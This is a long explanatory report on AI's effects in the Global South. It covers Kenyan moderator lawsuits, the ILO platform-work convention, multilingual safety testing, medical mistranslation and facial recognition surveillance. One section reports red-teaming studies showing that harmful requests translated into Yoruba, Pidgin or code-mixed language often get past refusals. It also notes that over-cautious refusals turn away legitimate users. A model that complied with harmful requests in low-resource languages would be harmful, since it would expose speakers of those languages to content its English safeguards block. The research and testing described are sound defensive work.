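Kenya's courts have had to decide whether a contractor's workers can sue the client company. Sama began labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was also moderating content for the whole African region, according to Tech-ish, a technology news site. That year Daniel Motaung, a moderator there, led an attempt to form a union, and Sama fired him. Vota recounts that Sama accused him in the dismissal letter of putting its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging human trafficking and union-busting.

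In January 2023 Sama announced that it was giving up content moderation and cut about 200 jobs. A group of 184 former moderators (185 in some accounts) went to court over the dismissals. Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it is not registered there. Its appeal failed in September 2024, which allowed the case to go to trial, according to a chronology from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In February 2026 the court postponed a ruling again. The petitioners in the Kenyan cases want more than $1.6 billion in compensation, HapaKenya (2026) reports.

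Sama had meanwhile turned to data annotation, and Meta was still a major client. On 16 April 2026 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 Nairobi staff because Meta had ended a large contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Annepeace Alwala, who runs Sama's Kenyan operation, called this the normal turnover of client programmes. She also said the affected staff had living wages, medical cover and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners, as TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026) reports.

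HapaKenya mentions speculation about another motive. Two weeks earlier, Kenya's data protection commissioner had confirmed an inquiry into privacy violations involving Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses.

More claims have followed. Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, over trauma and exploitation, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not conform.

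Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets in November 2026, and that it blamed the lawsuits in a letter to creditors. If the moderators win, Sama, which employed them, may no longer exist or may have little money left to pay them, so Meta's liability matters most. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that works on technology in Africa, has called for compensation, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the group objects to workers having to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits stays at a distance.

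Meta's exit may also make later claims harder. In a separate suit over hate speech in Ethiopia, the High Court took jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). People who sue over work done after the centre closed may need a different argument for jurisdiction.

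The workers can expect little help from the Kenyan government. Gathimba argues that it wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively sided with Meta. Kinyua accuses Kenya's president of giving away the country's educated young workforce to win favour with men like Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. She also says that the Business Laws (Amendment) Act of 2024 lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company behind it. The main suits against Meta predate the Act, but if Kinyua reads it correctly, future moderators whose employer had collapsed could not sue any company able to pay them.

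### Would enforcement drive the jobs away?

Kenyan officials have a serious reason to want this work. Vota describes a randomised study by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar of 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Applicants who got both the training and a job referral to Sama later earned 37% more a month than a comparison group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. For women, the pay gain was 60%. Those who received only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years.

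The benefit therefore seems to have come from the job itself. The study's design is stronger than that of any of the worker surveys because it assigned referrals at random. If Nairobi loses such jobs because of lawsuits, the lawsuits hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. But higher pay does not make a job safe.

Sama's letter to its creditors supports the objection, though a failing company has reasons to blame someone else. The other evidence is mixed. Meta kept sending Sama annotation work for about three years after the moderators went to court, and the Venezuelan family Posada studied lost its income without any lawsuit.

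The Canadian company Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 when its contract to moderate for Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the Barcelona workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, and a small union is now suing Telus and Meta over what it calls retaliation. The case could support either the view that Meta ends such contracts whatever local workers do, or the view that workers who take legal action put their jobs at risk. Spain's stronger labour institutions did not save the jobs, but they gave the main unions a chance to negotiate the redundancy package.

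Vota, who once promoted this kind of outsourcing as a way out of poverty, instead blames development funders for treating it as a strategy without accounting for the risk that one large client would leave. Nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills look for work in the same city at once. One experienced labeller told WageIndicator that other employers place no value on his skills.

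Enforcement probably makes a country somewhat less attractive to clients who want cheap labour and few obligations. This is mainly an argument against Kenya acting alone, and a much weaker one against rules that also cover its competitors, such as the Philippines and Colombia.

### The new convention on platform work

The closest thing to such rules is Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of the International Labour Organization's 187 member states, adopted it in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the convention covers data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi and delivery work.

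Every platform worker, including the self-employed, has the right to form a union, bargain collectively and work in a safe and healthy environment. Forced and child labour are banned. Companies must explain how automated systems affect the work, and a worker who loses her account or her pay can ask for a written explanation and a review involving a person. Governments must guarantee a minimum wage to employees, but need only consider one for other platform workers.

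The Convention would therefore do more for some data workers than for others. Posada's family could have challenged a closed account, and the ban on child labour might have kept the son off the platform, but they might have had no remedy against falling rates or tasks that stopped appearing. An offer of 30 cents for 1,000 tasks could remain legal if the worker is self-employed and her government decides against a minimum rate. The ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026) mentions only encouraging states to extend adequate pay to people outside an employment relationship.

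The Convention may do less for moderators who work in an office. According to *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a preliminary legal analysis, the Convention defines a digital labour platform as an entity that organises or facilitates work through digital technologies and automated decision-making. An outsourcing firm might fit that definition if it manages its staff through automated queues, but might not if it relies on human supervisors. Its staff are usually employees already, so they have less to gain from the rules on classification. They most need a claim against the client, but a company that only buys labels is less clearly a platform.

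Labour groups were pleased with parts of the result. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* counts the definitions and scope as a win for workers, but considers the Convention as a whole a compromise in which workers gave up other demands. The conference also ran out of time to finish the non-binding recommendation that would have guided governments in implementing the Convention.

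*ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* (Garcia, 2026) points out that countries must still ratify the Convention and write it into national law. The United States, home to many of the companies that order this work, voted against it. Bangladesh, Argentina and Chile abstained, which suggests that not all Southern governments share the priorities of Southern worker associations.

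### "Safely made"

On 15 and 16 April 2026, the Global Center on AI Governance and Careful Industries, a British organisation, held a workshop in Nairobi on what AI safety should mean, with contributions from the Data Labelers Association. Sama issued its redundancy notices on the second day. The participants considered safety as an "embodied" experience, one that people feel in their bodies and minds. On this view, a system should be safely made and safe to deploy, use and maintain.

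A frontier test might show that a chatbot refuses to help build a weapon, and a study of a particular welfare office might show that it is safe to deploy there. Neither would reveal that a data worker in Nairobi who helped train it stopped sleeping after months of reading about abuse. The first part of the workshop's formula covers her, and the word "maintain" covers the people who keep labelling the chatbot's failures after release.

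"Safety" has long covered workers as well as customers, so data work can be a safety problem even when the product is safe to use. The obvious objection is that this conflates product safety with working conditions, since a shirt from a dangerous factory is safe to wear, labour law deals with the factory, and calling the shirt unsafe would only confuse the customer. But health and safety at work is one of the oldest uses of the word, and the new Convention includes it among its basic protections. The workshop's claim is in part this older idea applied to an industry that seldom uses it.

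The comparison with a shirt is also imperfect, because bad factory conditions don't necessarily weaken the seams, while bad conditions for data workers might weaken a safety filter. The harms that workers report vary widely in how likely they are to do so.

| Harm | Effect on the worker's health | Possible effect on the model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Long exposure to abuse and violence | Direct | Poor labels, or the loss of experienced people |
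| A few seconds for each item | Stress and missed breaks | Hurried mistakes |
| Pay below a living income | Exhaustion from very long hours | Mistakes through tiredness |
| Sudden loss of work | Insecurity and distress | Probably small |

The case for treating data work as an AI safety problem is strongest for exposure and time pressure. Making models safe can injure workers directly, and their working conditions may affect how well the models behave. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would also include both, since it covers harm from development. Low pay and sudden redundancy are mainly labour issues. One can stretch "safety" to cover them because poor people work until they are ill, but this happens in most badly paid industries, and a union or a minimum wage would do more about it than a safety institute.

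Calling the 184 moderators' injuries a failure of AI safety would not have helped them much. Kenyan employment law already gave them a legal argument, and they have spent years waiting for a ruling. Their obstacles are slow courts and a client that denies being answerable in Kenya.

Calling data work a safety problem could matter before a company releases a model. A labour inspector in Nairobi can look at shifts and counselling but probably cannot tell which product used the labels, and may not learn who the client is. An institute that tests the product deals directly with the developer. It could ask who labelled the abusive material, how long they had for each item and what care they received. If the developer refused to answer, the institute could treat that as a gap in the evidence that the model is safe.

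## Languages that safety testing leaves out

A safety filter built from labelled examples works best in the languages of those examples, most of which are in English. A chatbot that refuses to write insults about an ethnic group in English may write them in Hausa, Bengali or Quechua. It may also refuse a harmless question in one of these languages, or answer a different question from the one asked.

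### Where the safeguards weaken

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, and far more text exists online in English than in Hausa. Researchers call Hausa a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Even models built on dozens of languages perform well in only a few of them, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

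Models then undergo safety training that relies on data workers' labels and ratings. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, observes that developers build and check this training almost exclusively in English and other well-resourced languages. Some of the training carries over to other languages because models tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways across languages. This similarity is weaker for languages in which a model has seen little text, so the model may be able to answer a Hausa request but fail to connect it to the English requests it was trained to refuse. Faruna (2026) argues in *LSR* that this failure is a property of safety training itself and that developers cannot fix it by blocking individual prompts.

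A filter trained on English examples can miss an insult that most Nigerians would recognise. It can also fail on code-mixing. Many people write this way every day, using two or more languages, such as Hindi and English, in one sentence or conversation.

Testing should catch these faults, but only if the testers use the language. Faults that no test covers stay in the model until a user notices and complains. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) draws on interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries. No AI company Popken and Raman spoke to said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

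A model with a poor grasp of a language can also fail on harmless requests, either refusing because one word looks dangerous or misreading the question and replying with nonsense. *AfriGuard* (2026) points out that refusals alone are an incomplete measure of safety, since an over-cautious model turns away people with legitimate requests. TukaBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) for African languages, therefore includes harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Figures on how often models give harmful answers are still much easier to find than figures on how often they wrongly refuse harmless questions.

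### What the tests have found

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, February 2026) brings together four studies of these failures. One tested versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi on 3,150 translated prompts in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers far more often in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), though the summary gives no rate for each. A second study looked at code-mixing, where a prompt combines languages. Harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% in mixed language, with rates above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases.

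In the third study, which covered 11 cultures, small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard toxicity scores still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. In the fourth, researchers corrected facts in a model in English, then checked the same facts in seven other languages. The corrections often failed to reach Hindi, Tamil and Kannada, so a developer who fixes a fault in English may leave it in place for millions of other users. The study counts even Hindi as low-resource, so the term has little to do with how many people speak a language.

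Banerjee is the first author of all four studies, so the paper summarizes one group's work more than it surveys the field. The 69% also comes mainly from requests that researchers rewrote for the test. The same weakness appeared with messages in which people had mixed languages naturally, but the figure does not measure how often ordinary Hindi speakers receive harmful answers.

The most useful figures for West Africa come from Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They adapted or wrote 400 harmful requests in English, on subjects such as ethnic stereotypes and Nigerian elections, translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and gave all three versions to six models. Native speakers then scored a sample of 2,160 responses, 120 per model in each language.

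| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Pidgin | Harmful answers, Yoruba | Yoruba prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |

Qwen3 looks the safest in Yoruba only because it understood almost nothing and so gave almost no harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes only repeated the prompt. GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba requests but refused only 1% of them, compared with 47% in English. Aya 101, designed to cover 101 languages, did badly in all three languages, so adding a language to the training data is not enough. Across the six models, Pidgin requests for cultural stereotypes and discrimination succeeded most often, at 44%.

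Each figure is based on 120 answers, so a rate near 40% could be off by about nine percentage points either way. GPT-4o mini's 23-point gap between English and Yoruba is too large to be due to chance, but Llama 3.1 8B's 12-point gap between English and Pidgin might not be. Some comprehension scores are also odd, such as GPT-4o mini's 50% for English prompts, which is lower than its score for Yoruba. Perhaps the annotators did not count a short refusal as evidence of understanding.

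Other African benchmarks also show worse results in African languages than in English, but they are harder to interpret. Faruna wrote harmful requests directly in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, and found that refusals were weaker than in English. Anyanwu and colleagues note that this test used a small dataset, a single model and automatic detection of refusals. They also describe UbuntuGuard, which tests in ten African languages whether models follow a stated policy. One model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 36.94 out of 100 in English to 1.41, but even the English score was poor.

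### The safety institutes' joint test

Government institutes have also tested models in several languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test led by Singapore's institute, with partners including Kenya, Japan and the UK. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. On average across languages, human annotators found about 15% of one model's answers and about 26% of the other's unacceptable. The models did only slightly worse in other languages than in English, with results generally within 10 to 15% of the English result. In Swahili, however, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories of harm.

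The gaps are much smaller than some of those in the Nigerian study, but the two tests are hard to compare. The institutes mixed harmless prompts with harmful ones, and counted an irrelevant answer as unacceptable even if it was safe. They also translated existing prompts, some of which mentioned Japanese celebrities, while more than half of the Nigerian prompts were new and about Nigerian life.

The exercise was meant mainly to improve testing methods, and one of its lessons is that automated marking is unreliable. Testers like to have a second AI model mark the answers because people are slow and expensive. The marking model disagreed with human annotators on 15% of the Telugu answers and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. It often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Most languages had only a few human annotators to correct its mistakes.

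The institutes chose languages for which they had native speakers available. Their list omits Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Neither the list nor any of the benchmarks above includes an Indigenous language of Latin America, such as Quechua or Guaraní.

### What an average hides

Even when testers do include a language, the published result can conceal it. Suppose a developer tests a model on 2,000 harmful prompts, 95% of them in English and 5% in Swahili. The model fails on 1% of the 1,900 English prompts, which is 19 failures, and on 20% of the 100 Swahili prompts, which is 20. The overall failure rate is:

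0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The developer can truthfully announce that the model handled 98% of harmful prompts safely. But the model failed on one in five Swahili prompts, 20 times the English rate. Swahili prompts made up a twentieth of the test and accounted for more than half of the failures. If the developer dropped Swahili from the test, the reported failure rate would fall from 2% to 1%, even though the model would be no safer.

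Researchers and Southern groups want safety test results reported separately for each language. Anyanwu and colleagues argue that Nigerian policymakers should require a safety assessment in the relevant language before anyone deploys a system there. Banerjee and colleagues want developers to check every safety fix in low-resource languages. Thirteen developers promised in New Delhi to improve their testing in underrepresented languages, but outsiders can judge whether they have done so only if the companies publish results for each language.

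Separate rates for each language take more work to produce. In the example, 20 failures in 100 Swahili prompts could reflect a true failure rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%. A precise figure would take several hundred prompts, with native speakers to write them and mark the answers, and a proposed benchmark suite for 25 or more African languages would repeat that work for each one. Developers would also need to report how often the model understands the prompts. Otherwise, they could present Qwen3's 1% harmful-answer rate in Yoruba as evidence of safety even if the model had not understood the prompts. A third figure, the rate at which the model wrongly refuses harmless requests, would show whether the developer had made the model safer by making it less useful.

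### Antibiotics translated as insecticide

The UN scientific panel uses Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, to illustrate the danger. Machine translation turned a statement that a patient had received intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. It also translated smallpox as syphilis and gonorrhoea as diabetes. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless adapted and tested for the local language and culture.

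The examples come from Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They used Google Translate to put 500 English sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya. Half came from World Health Organization documents and half from a Boston hospital's discharge notes. Native speakers rated the results, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

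"Antibiotic" consistently became "insecticide" in Tigrinya. In Amharic, an instruction to apply a gauze dressing became an instruction to wear a gasoline cloth, and another gave the dose of amoxicillin without naming the drug. Some errors would be harder for a patient to spot. One translation dropped the "non" from "strict non-weight bearing", which reversed the doctor's order. Another changed five pounds to five kilograms in advice on when to call the doctor about weight gain.

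In the sentences addressed to patients, more than 17% of the mistranslations in each language could have carried a high clinical risk. To get a wide variety of errors, the researchers selected sentences partly by how much their meaning changed when Google Translate translated them back into English, and partly by how many medical terms they contained. The figure therefore does not estimate how often the software endangers people. The study involved no patients, and the UN panel does not report that anyone came to harm.

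It is still good evidence of a hazard, because doctors already use such tools when they have no interpreter. A doctor in Boston who cannot read Tigrinya has no obvious way to notice the insecticide, though translating the text back into English can help. Rewording the original sentence, or translating it through a related language, removed some errors but introduced others. Orembo cites the mistranslations as failures that frontier tests rarely reveal, because testers seldom include these languages.

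### Facebook and the war in Tigray

A lawsuit in Kenya concerns an older kind of system, the software that decides which posts Facebook users see. In late 2021, during the war between Ethiopia's government and Tigrayan forces, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, of links to the Tigrayan side. His son, Abrham Meareg, told Goldberg (2026, *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'*) that the accusations were false and appeared with the professor's home address. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead.

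Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute sued Meta in December 2022. Fisseha, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful content during the war. The killing is not in doubt, but it is still only alleged that the algorithms spread the posts more widely than they would otherwise have travelled, that this contributed to the killing, and that Meta is legally responsible.

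When the High Court took jurisdiction, it rejected Meta's argument that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in American courts. It also found that the petition raised substantial questions about fundamental rights. According to Gathimba, the judges were due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026.

Language explains part of what allegedly went wrong. Facebook users called the professor a "snake". A filter trained on English slurs would probably ignore such an ordinary word, but readers in the middle of an ethnic war could take it as encouragement to kill. But better language technology might not have been enough. Ethiopian members of Meta's "trusted partner" programme, who knew the context, say the company was complacent when they reported dangerous posts. One recalled hearing that Facebook's staff were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also writes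 that the company preferred milder measures to removing posts because removal would have reduced user engagement. If that is right, Meta's priorities were at least as much to blame as its filters. Gathimba's article is an opinion piece sympathetic to the petitioners, and the court has yet to test these claims.

### Are newer models closing the gap?

The most obvious objection to the benchmark results is that they are out of date. Developers released all six models in the Nigerian study in 2024 or the first half of 2025. The institutes' joint test is older still. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced it in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). None of the models in either study is among the leaders at the end of 2026.

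Even the old models give some reason for optimism. Gemini 2.0 Flash interpreted 92% of the Yoruba prompts correctly and was slightly less likely to give a harmful answer in Yoruba than in English, so good comprehension and safe behaviour can go together. Repairs may also take fairly few resources. Banerjee and colleagues describe one method that improved safety in all ten languages by adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and another that recovered about 80% of the safety lost to code-mixing.

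The UN panel takes the opposite view and states that gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages are "not narrowing". Its support is thin because it cites two surveys of research on bias and a list of research questions, but showing a trend requires repeating the same test on successive models. The panel could publish such a comparison in its first comprehensive report, planned for 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

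As models get better at a language, they may also give more harmful answers in it before they give fewer. In Yoruba, the two models that understood least gave few harmful answers, GPT-4o mini understood most of the requests and gave the most harmful answers, and Gemini understood nearly everything and gave few. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the explanation is plausible. A model has to understand a request before its answer can do much harm, and it may learn a language well enough to help before it learns to refuse in it. The risk could now be rising in languages that models are only beginning to handle.

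The best commercial models are probably closing the gap in widely spoken languages such as Swahili, but that is of limited help to someone whose school or clinic runs a small, free model from 2024. The stakes may also be higher for such users. Popken and Raman found that people in the South tended to use language models for more ambitious work than people in the North, and sometimes used them in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists where these were scarce.

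Developers have their own reason to keep working on multilingual safety testing. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the industry-led Frontier Model Forum, warns that safety training can weaken in lower-resource and mixed languages. It focuses on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. People who care mainly about frontier risk should want multilingual testing too, because a weapons safeguard that works only in English gives poor protection. But if companies act only for that reason, they might fix Hausa answers about pathogens without addressing the ethnic stereotypes.

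### Who controls the language data

Better testing and training need more data from people who speak these languages, some of whom have reason to be wary. Anyanwu and colleagues report that the Amplify Initiative collected 8,091 test queries in seven languages, including Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, from 155 experts. Such data can make a foreign company's product safer and easier to sell in Nigeria. Critics call this kind of collection extractive when contributors are paid little or nothing and have no say in what happens to the data. The UN panel sees ownership as part of the problem and wants changes in who develops, defines, owns and governs AI systems.

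The dilemma is especially difficult with health data. Nigatu and colleagues partly blame the mistranslations on a shortage of digital medical text in Amharic and Tigrinya. Local hospitals could supply it, but their patients would give up private records to improve software they may never own or control. Refusing would protect the records but leave future patients exposed to errors like the insecticide mistranslation.

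Faruna put the *LSR* test data online, where a university in Ibadan can use them as freely as a company in California. But a developer that trains on a public test can raise its score without making its model safer, so evaluators increasingly keep their tests private. As one compromise, a local university could hold the prompts, charge developers to have their models tested, and publish the failure rates for each language. The speakers would keep something of lasting value, and developers would not see the prompts in advance.

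The people who write and mark the prompts are also data workers, and they are exposed to hateful material just as the moderators in Nairobi are. Anyanwu and colleagues say they paid their annotators fairly and told them beforehand what they would be reading, and they thank them by name. This is a reasonable minimum, but it covers only the annotators. Nobody can consent on behalf of all of the about 42 million Yoruba speakers in Nigeria, Benin and Togo.

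Some speakers might prefer models to work less well in their language, because a model that can detect threats and insults in Tigrinya, for example, can also help a government find its critics.

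## Imported facial recognition and city surveillance

Many governments already own cameras that can pick a face out of a crowd, so they don't need better language models to find their critics. Most of them said they needed the cameras to fight crime. These systems make mistakes, as credit scores and chatbots do, but rights groups in the Global South object to them even when they are accurate.

### From the sales offer to the police stop

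Cities often buy facial recognition as part of a larger package. Britain's Institute of Development Studies describes "safe city" packages that include thousands of cameras, software that reads faces and number plates, and a control room where police can watch people's movements in real time. In the CIVICUS interview *AI*, CIPESA's director, Wairagala Wakabi, says that 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on such systems, mostly from Chinese companies. Nigeria, Mauritius and Kenya account for more than half of this. Several news outlets have repeated the total, but it comes from a single study, which Wakabi co-edited. He thinks the real figure is much higher, because governments often keep this spending secret.

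According to Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), the study found that Chinese banks make large loans that require the borrower to buy Chinese technology. The loans make the system affordable at first, but the city then depends on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) says African leaders accept the technology because of its price and availability, and because they hope it will fill gaps in infrastructure and deal with local security threats.

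Chinese firms dominate this market in Africa, but Israeli, South Korean and American firms also sell there, and buyers elsewhere have other suppliers. Delhi police extract data from phones with tools from Israel's Cellebrite and Sweden's MSAB, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Looking Back at the Camera* (2025). Their first facial recognition software came from an Indian company, Innefu Labs, so the problem is not limited to imported technology.

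Clearview AI, an American company, says it has collected more than 70 billion images of faces from public websites. France fined it €20 million and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million for doing this without a valid legal basis. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports that Argentina's security ministry bought a licence by direct award in October 2025 for $33,500. This contrast supports Orembo's argument that the same technology carries different risks under different institutions.

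The public may learn little about the purchase. Uganda's contract with the Chinese company Huawei is classified. In Buenos Aires, the local company Danaide won the contract six minutes after the city put it out to tender, according to Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*. A judge who later investigated could not find out who had supplied the algorithm. Biometric Update had reported in 2020 that it came from NtechLab, a Russian firm.

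Once the cameras are up, police load a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they are looking for. The software turns each passing face into a string of numbers, compares it with every face on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score is above the operator's chosen threshold, the system sends an alert.

Delhi's police treat any match above 80% similarity as positive, according to The Hindu's *Explained*. They can pursue a lower match if they have other evidence. They gave no reason for choosing 80%. The figure measures how alike two photographs are, not the chance that the police have found the right person, according to National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused*.

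An officer then stops someone, who may never learn that a camera was the reason, even if the stop was wrongful. In India, people whose faces the cameras capture have few ways to find out how the police use the data, or to challenge it, according to The News Minute's *Explained*.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a city's cameras scan 200,000 faces a day, and five of them belong to people on the watchlist. If the system catches four of the five and makes one false match for every 10,000 other people, it would produce about 20 false matches a day and only four correct ones.

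False alerts: 199,995 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 20

Correct alerts: 4

Share of alerts that are wrong: 20 ÷ (20 + 4) ≈ 83%

An officer who acts on an alert has only a one in six chance of stopping the right person, even though the vendor can truthfully say that the system is right about 99.99% of innocent passers-by. Wanted people are so rare in the crowd (a low base rate) that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces more false alerts than correct ones.

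A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people. If it cut false matches to one in 100,000 but caught only two of the five wanted people, half of the alerts would be correct.

The length of the watchlist also matters, because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. Officials and reporters have put Delhi's list at anywhere from 20,000 people to about 350,000. If a list of 20,000 produces 20 false alerts a day, one of 350,000 would produce roughly 350, though it would also find more people the police are looking for.

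Errors may also fall unevenly. Amnesty International notes that rights groups in Brazil, where police use facial recognition at sporting events, have warned of systematic misidentification that harms Black and Indigenous people. In the example, suppose darker-skinned people make up a fifth of passers-by and the software falsely matches them an illustrative six times as often as everyone else. The average error rate could still be one in 10,000, with 12 of the 20 false alerts falling on the 40,000 darker-skinned people and eight on the other 160,000. A fifth of the public would get three-fifths of the wrongful stops, and the published error rate would not show this disparity, just as results from a mostly English test don't show failures in Swahili.

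Facial recognition software tends to confuse people who look alike, so a watchlist that contains too many people from one group will also produce more false alerts about that group, even if the algorithm works equally well on every skin tone.

The best reply to these criticisms is that a trained person can compare the two photographs and reject most of the bad matches before police stop anyone. Argentina's security ministry says that its federal police use facial recognition only on evidence from existing investigations, and that a specialist treats the result as one indication among others. This safeguard works if the specialist is willing to overrule the software and has time to do so.

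### Police cameras in Kampala and Bulawayo

Uganda's police promised in 2019 that a $126 million camera system from Huawei would sharply reduce violent crime in Kampala. Opposition leaders feared the police would use it against demonstrators and doubted that an overburdened, corrupt force could solve crimes with the footage, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019).

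In November 2020 the arrest of two Ugandan presidential candidates set off protests in which more than 50 people died. Police arrested more than 836 suspects and confirmed that the cameras had helped them find some of these people, according to a Quartz Africa report carried by Yahoo, *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020). Others tend to leave out "some" when they repeat the figure. Segun and colleagues, for example, write that police credited the cameras with helping to track down and arrest all of the suspects. The figure is little help in judging how well the system works without knowing how many suspects the cameras helped find or how many alerts were mistaken. The report does establish that police used the cameras after anti-government protests, as the opposition had predicted.

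By then the network had 83 monitoring centres and 522 operators, and it had cost more than the combined annual budgets of Uganda's ministries for technology and science. No court supervised its use. President Yoweri Museveni's government had begun watching its opponents without China's help. Before the 2016 election it bought technology from Gamma Group, a British-based company, and reportedly used it to spy on them.

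The evidence from Bulawayo, in Zimbabwe, is weaker. Segun and colleagues report only that activists there fear the authorities could use new facial recognition cameras for surveillance. Wakabi says that Uganda and Zimbabwe both use such systems to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended, but he names no individual cases in the interview. Fear does not prove misuse, but it is reasonable where a government has a record of repression and no law limits its use of the cameras.

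Campaigners have changed little in Uganda so far. The local group Unwanted Witness has called on the government to follow international human rights law and has published allegations of spying on opponents. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Uganda* (2026) found that state surveillance continued to expand significantly in 2025.

### The Buenos Aires system in court

Police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola for robbery as he was leaving a Buenos Aires train station in 2019. The robbery had happened hundreds of miles away, in a place he had never visited, according to The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024). Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that he spent a week in jail because he had the same name as a suspect. The software may have recognised his face correctly, and the fault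 seems to have been in the records, where a test of the algorithm would not have found it.

The city had introduced its Fugitive Facial Recognition System that year to find people on a national list of arrest warrants. The list was in poor condition. A 2020 update cut it from 46,000 records to 33,000, and the official in charge of the list acknowledged that using it for facial recognition could lead to false positives.

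Two Argentine groups, the human rights organisation CELS and the information rights organisation ODIA, challenged the system in court in 2020. The case gave them access to evidence that information requests would probably never have produced. The warrant list held fewer than 40,000 people, but the city had made about ten million requests for biometric data from the national identity registry. According to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023), these requests covered 7.5 million people, more than twice the city's population. An expert examination also found entries in the search system for 15,459 people who were not on the warrant list. Biometric Update reports that the city had collected data on journalists, politicians and human rights activists.

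The city got the first judge removed from the case. The second, Judge Liberatori, ruled in September 2022 that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2023. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* describes the decision as unusual because it treats privacy as a collective right as well as an individual one. A collective right suits cases of mass surveillance, where each person's loss may look too small to justify a lawsuit.

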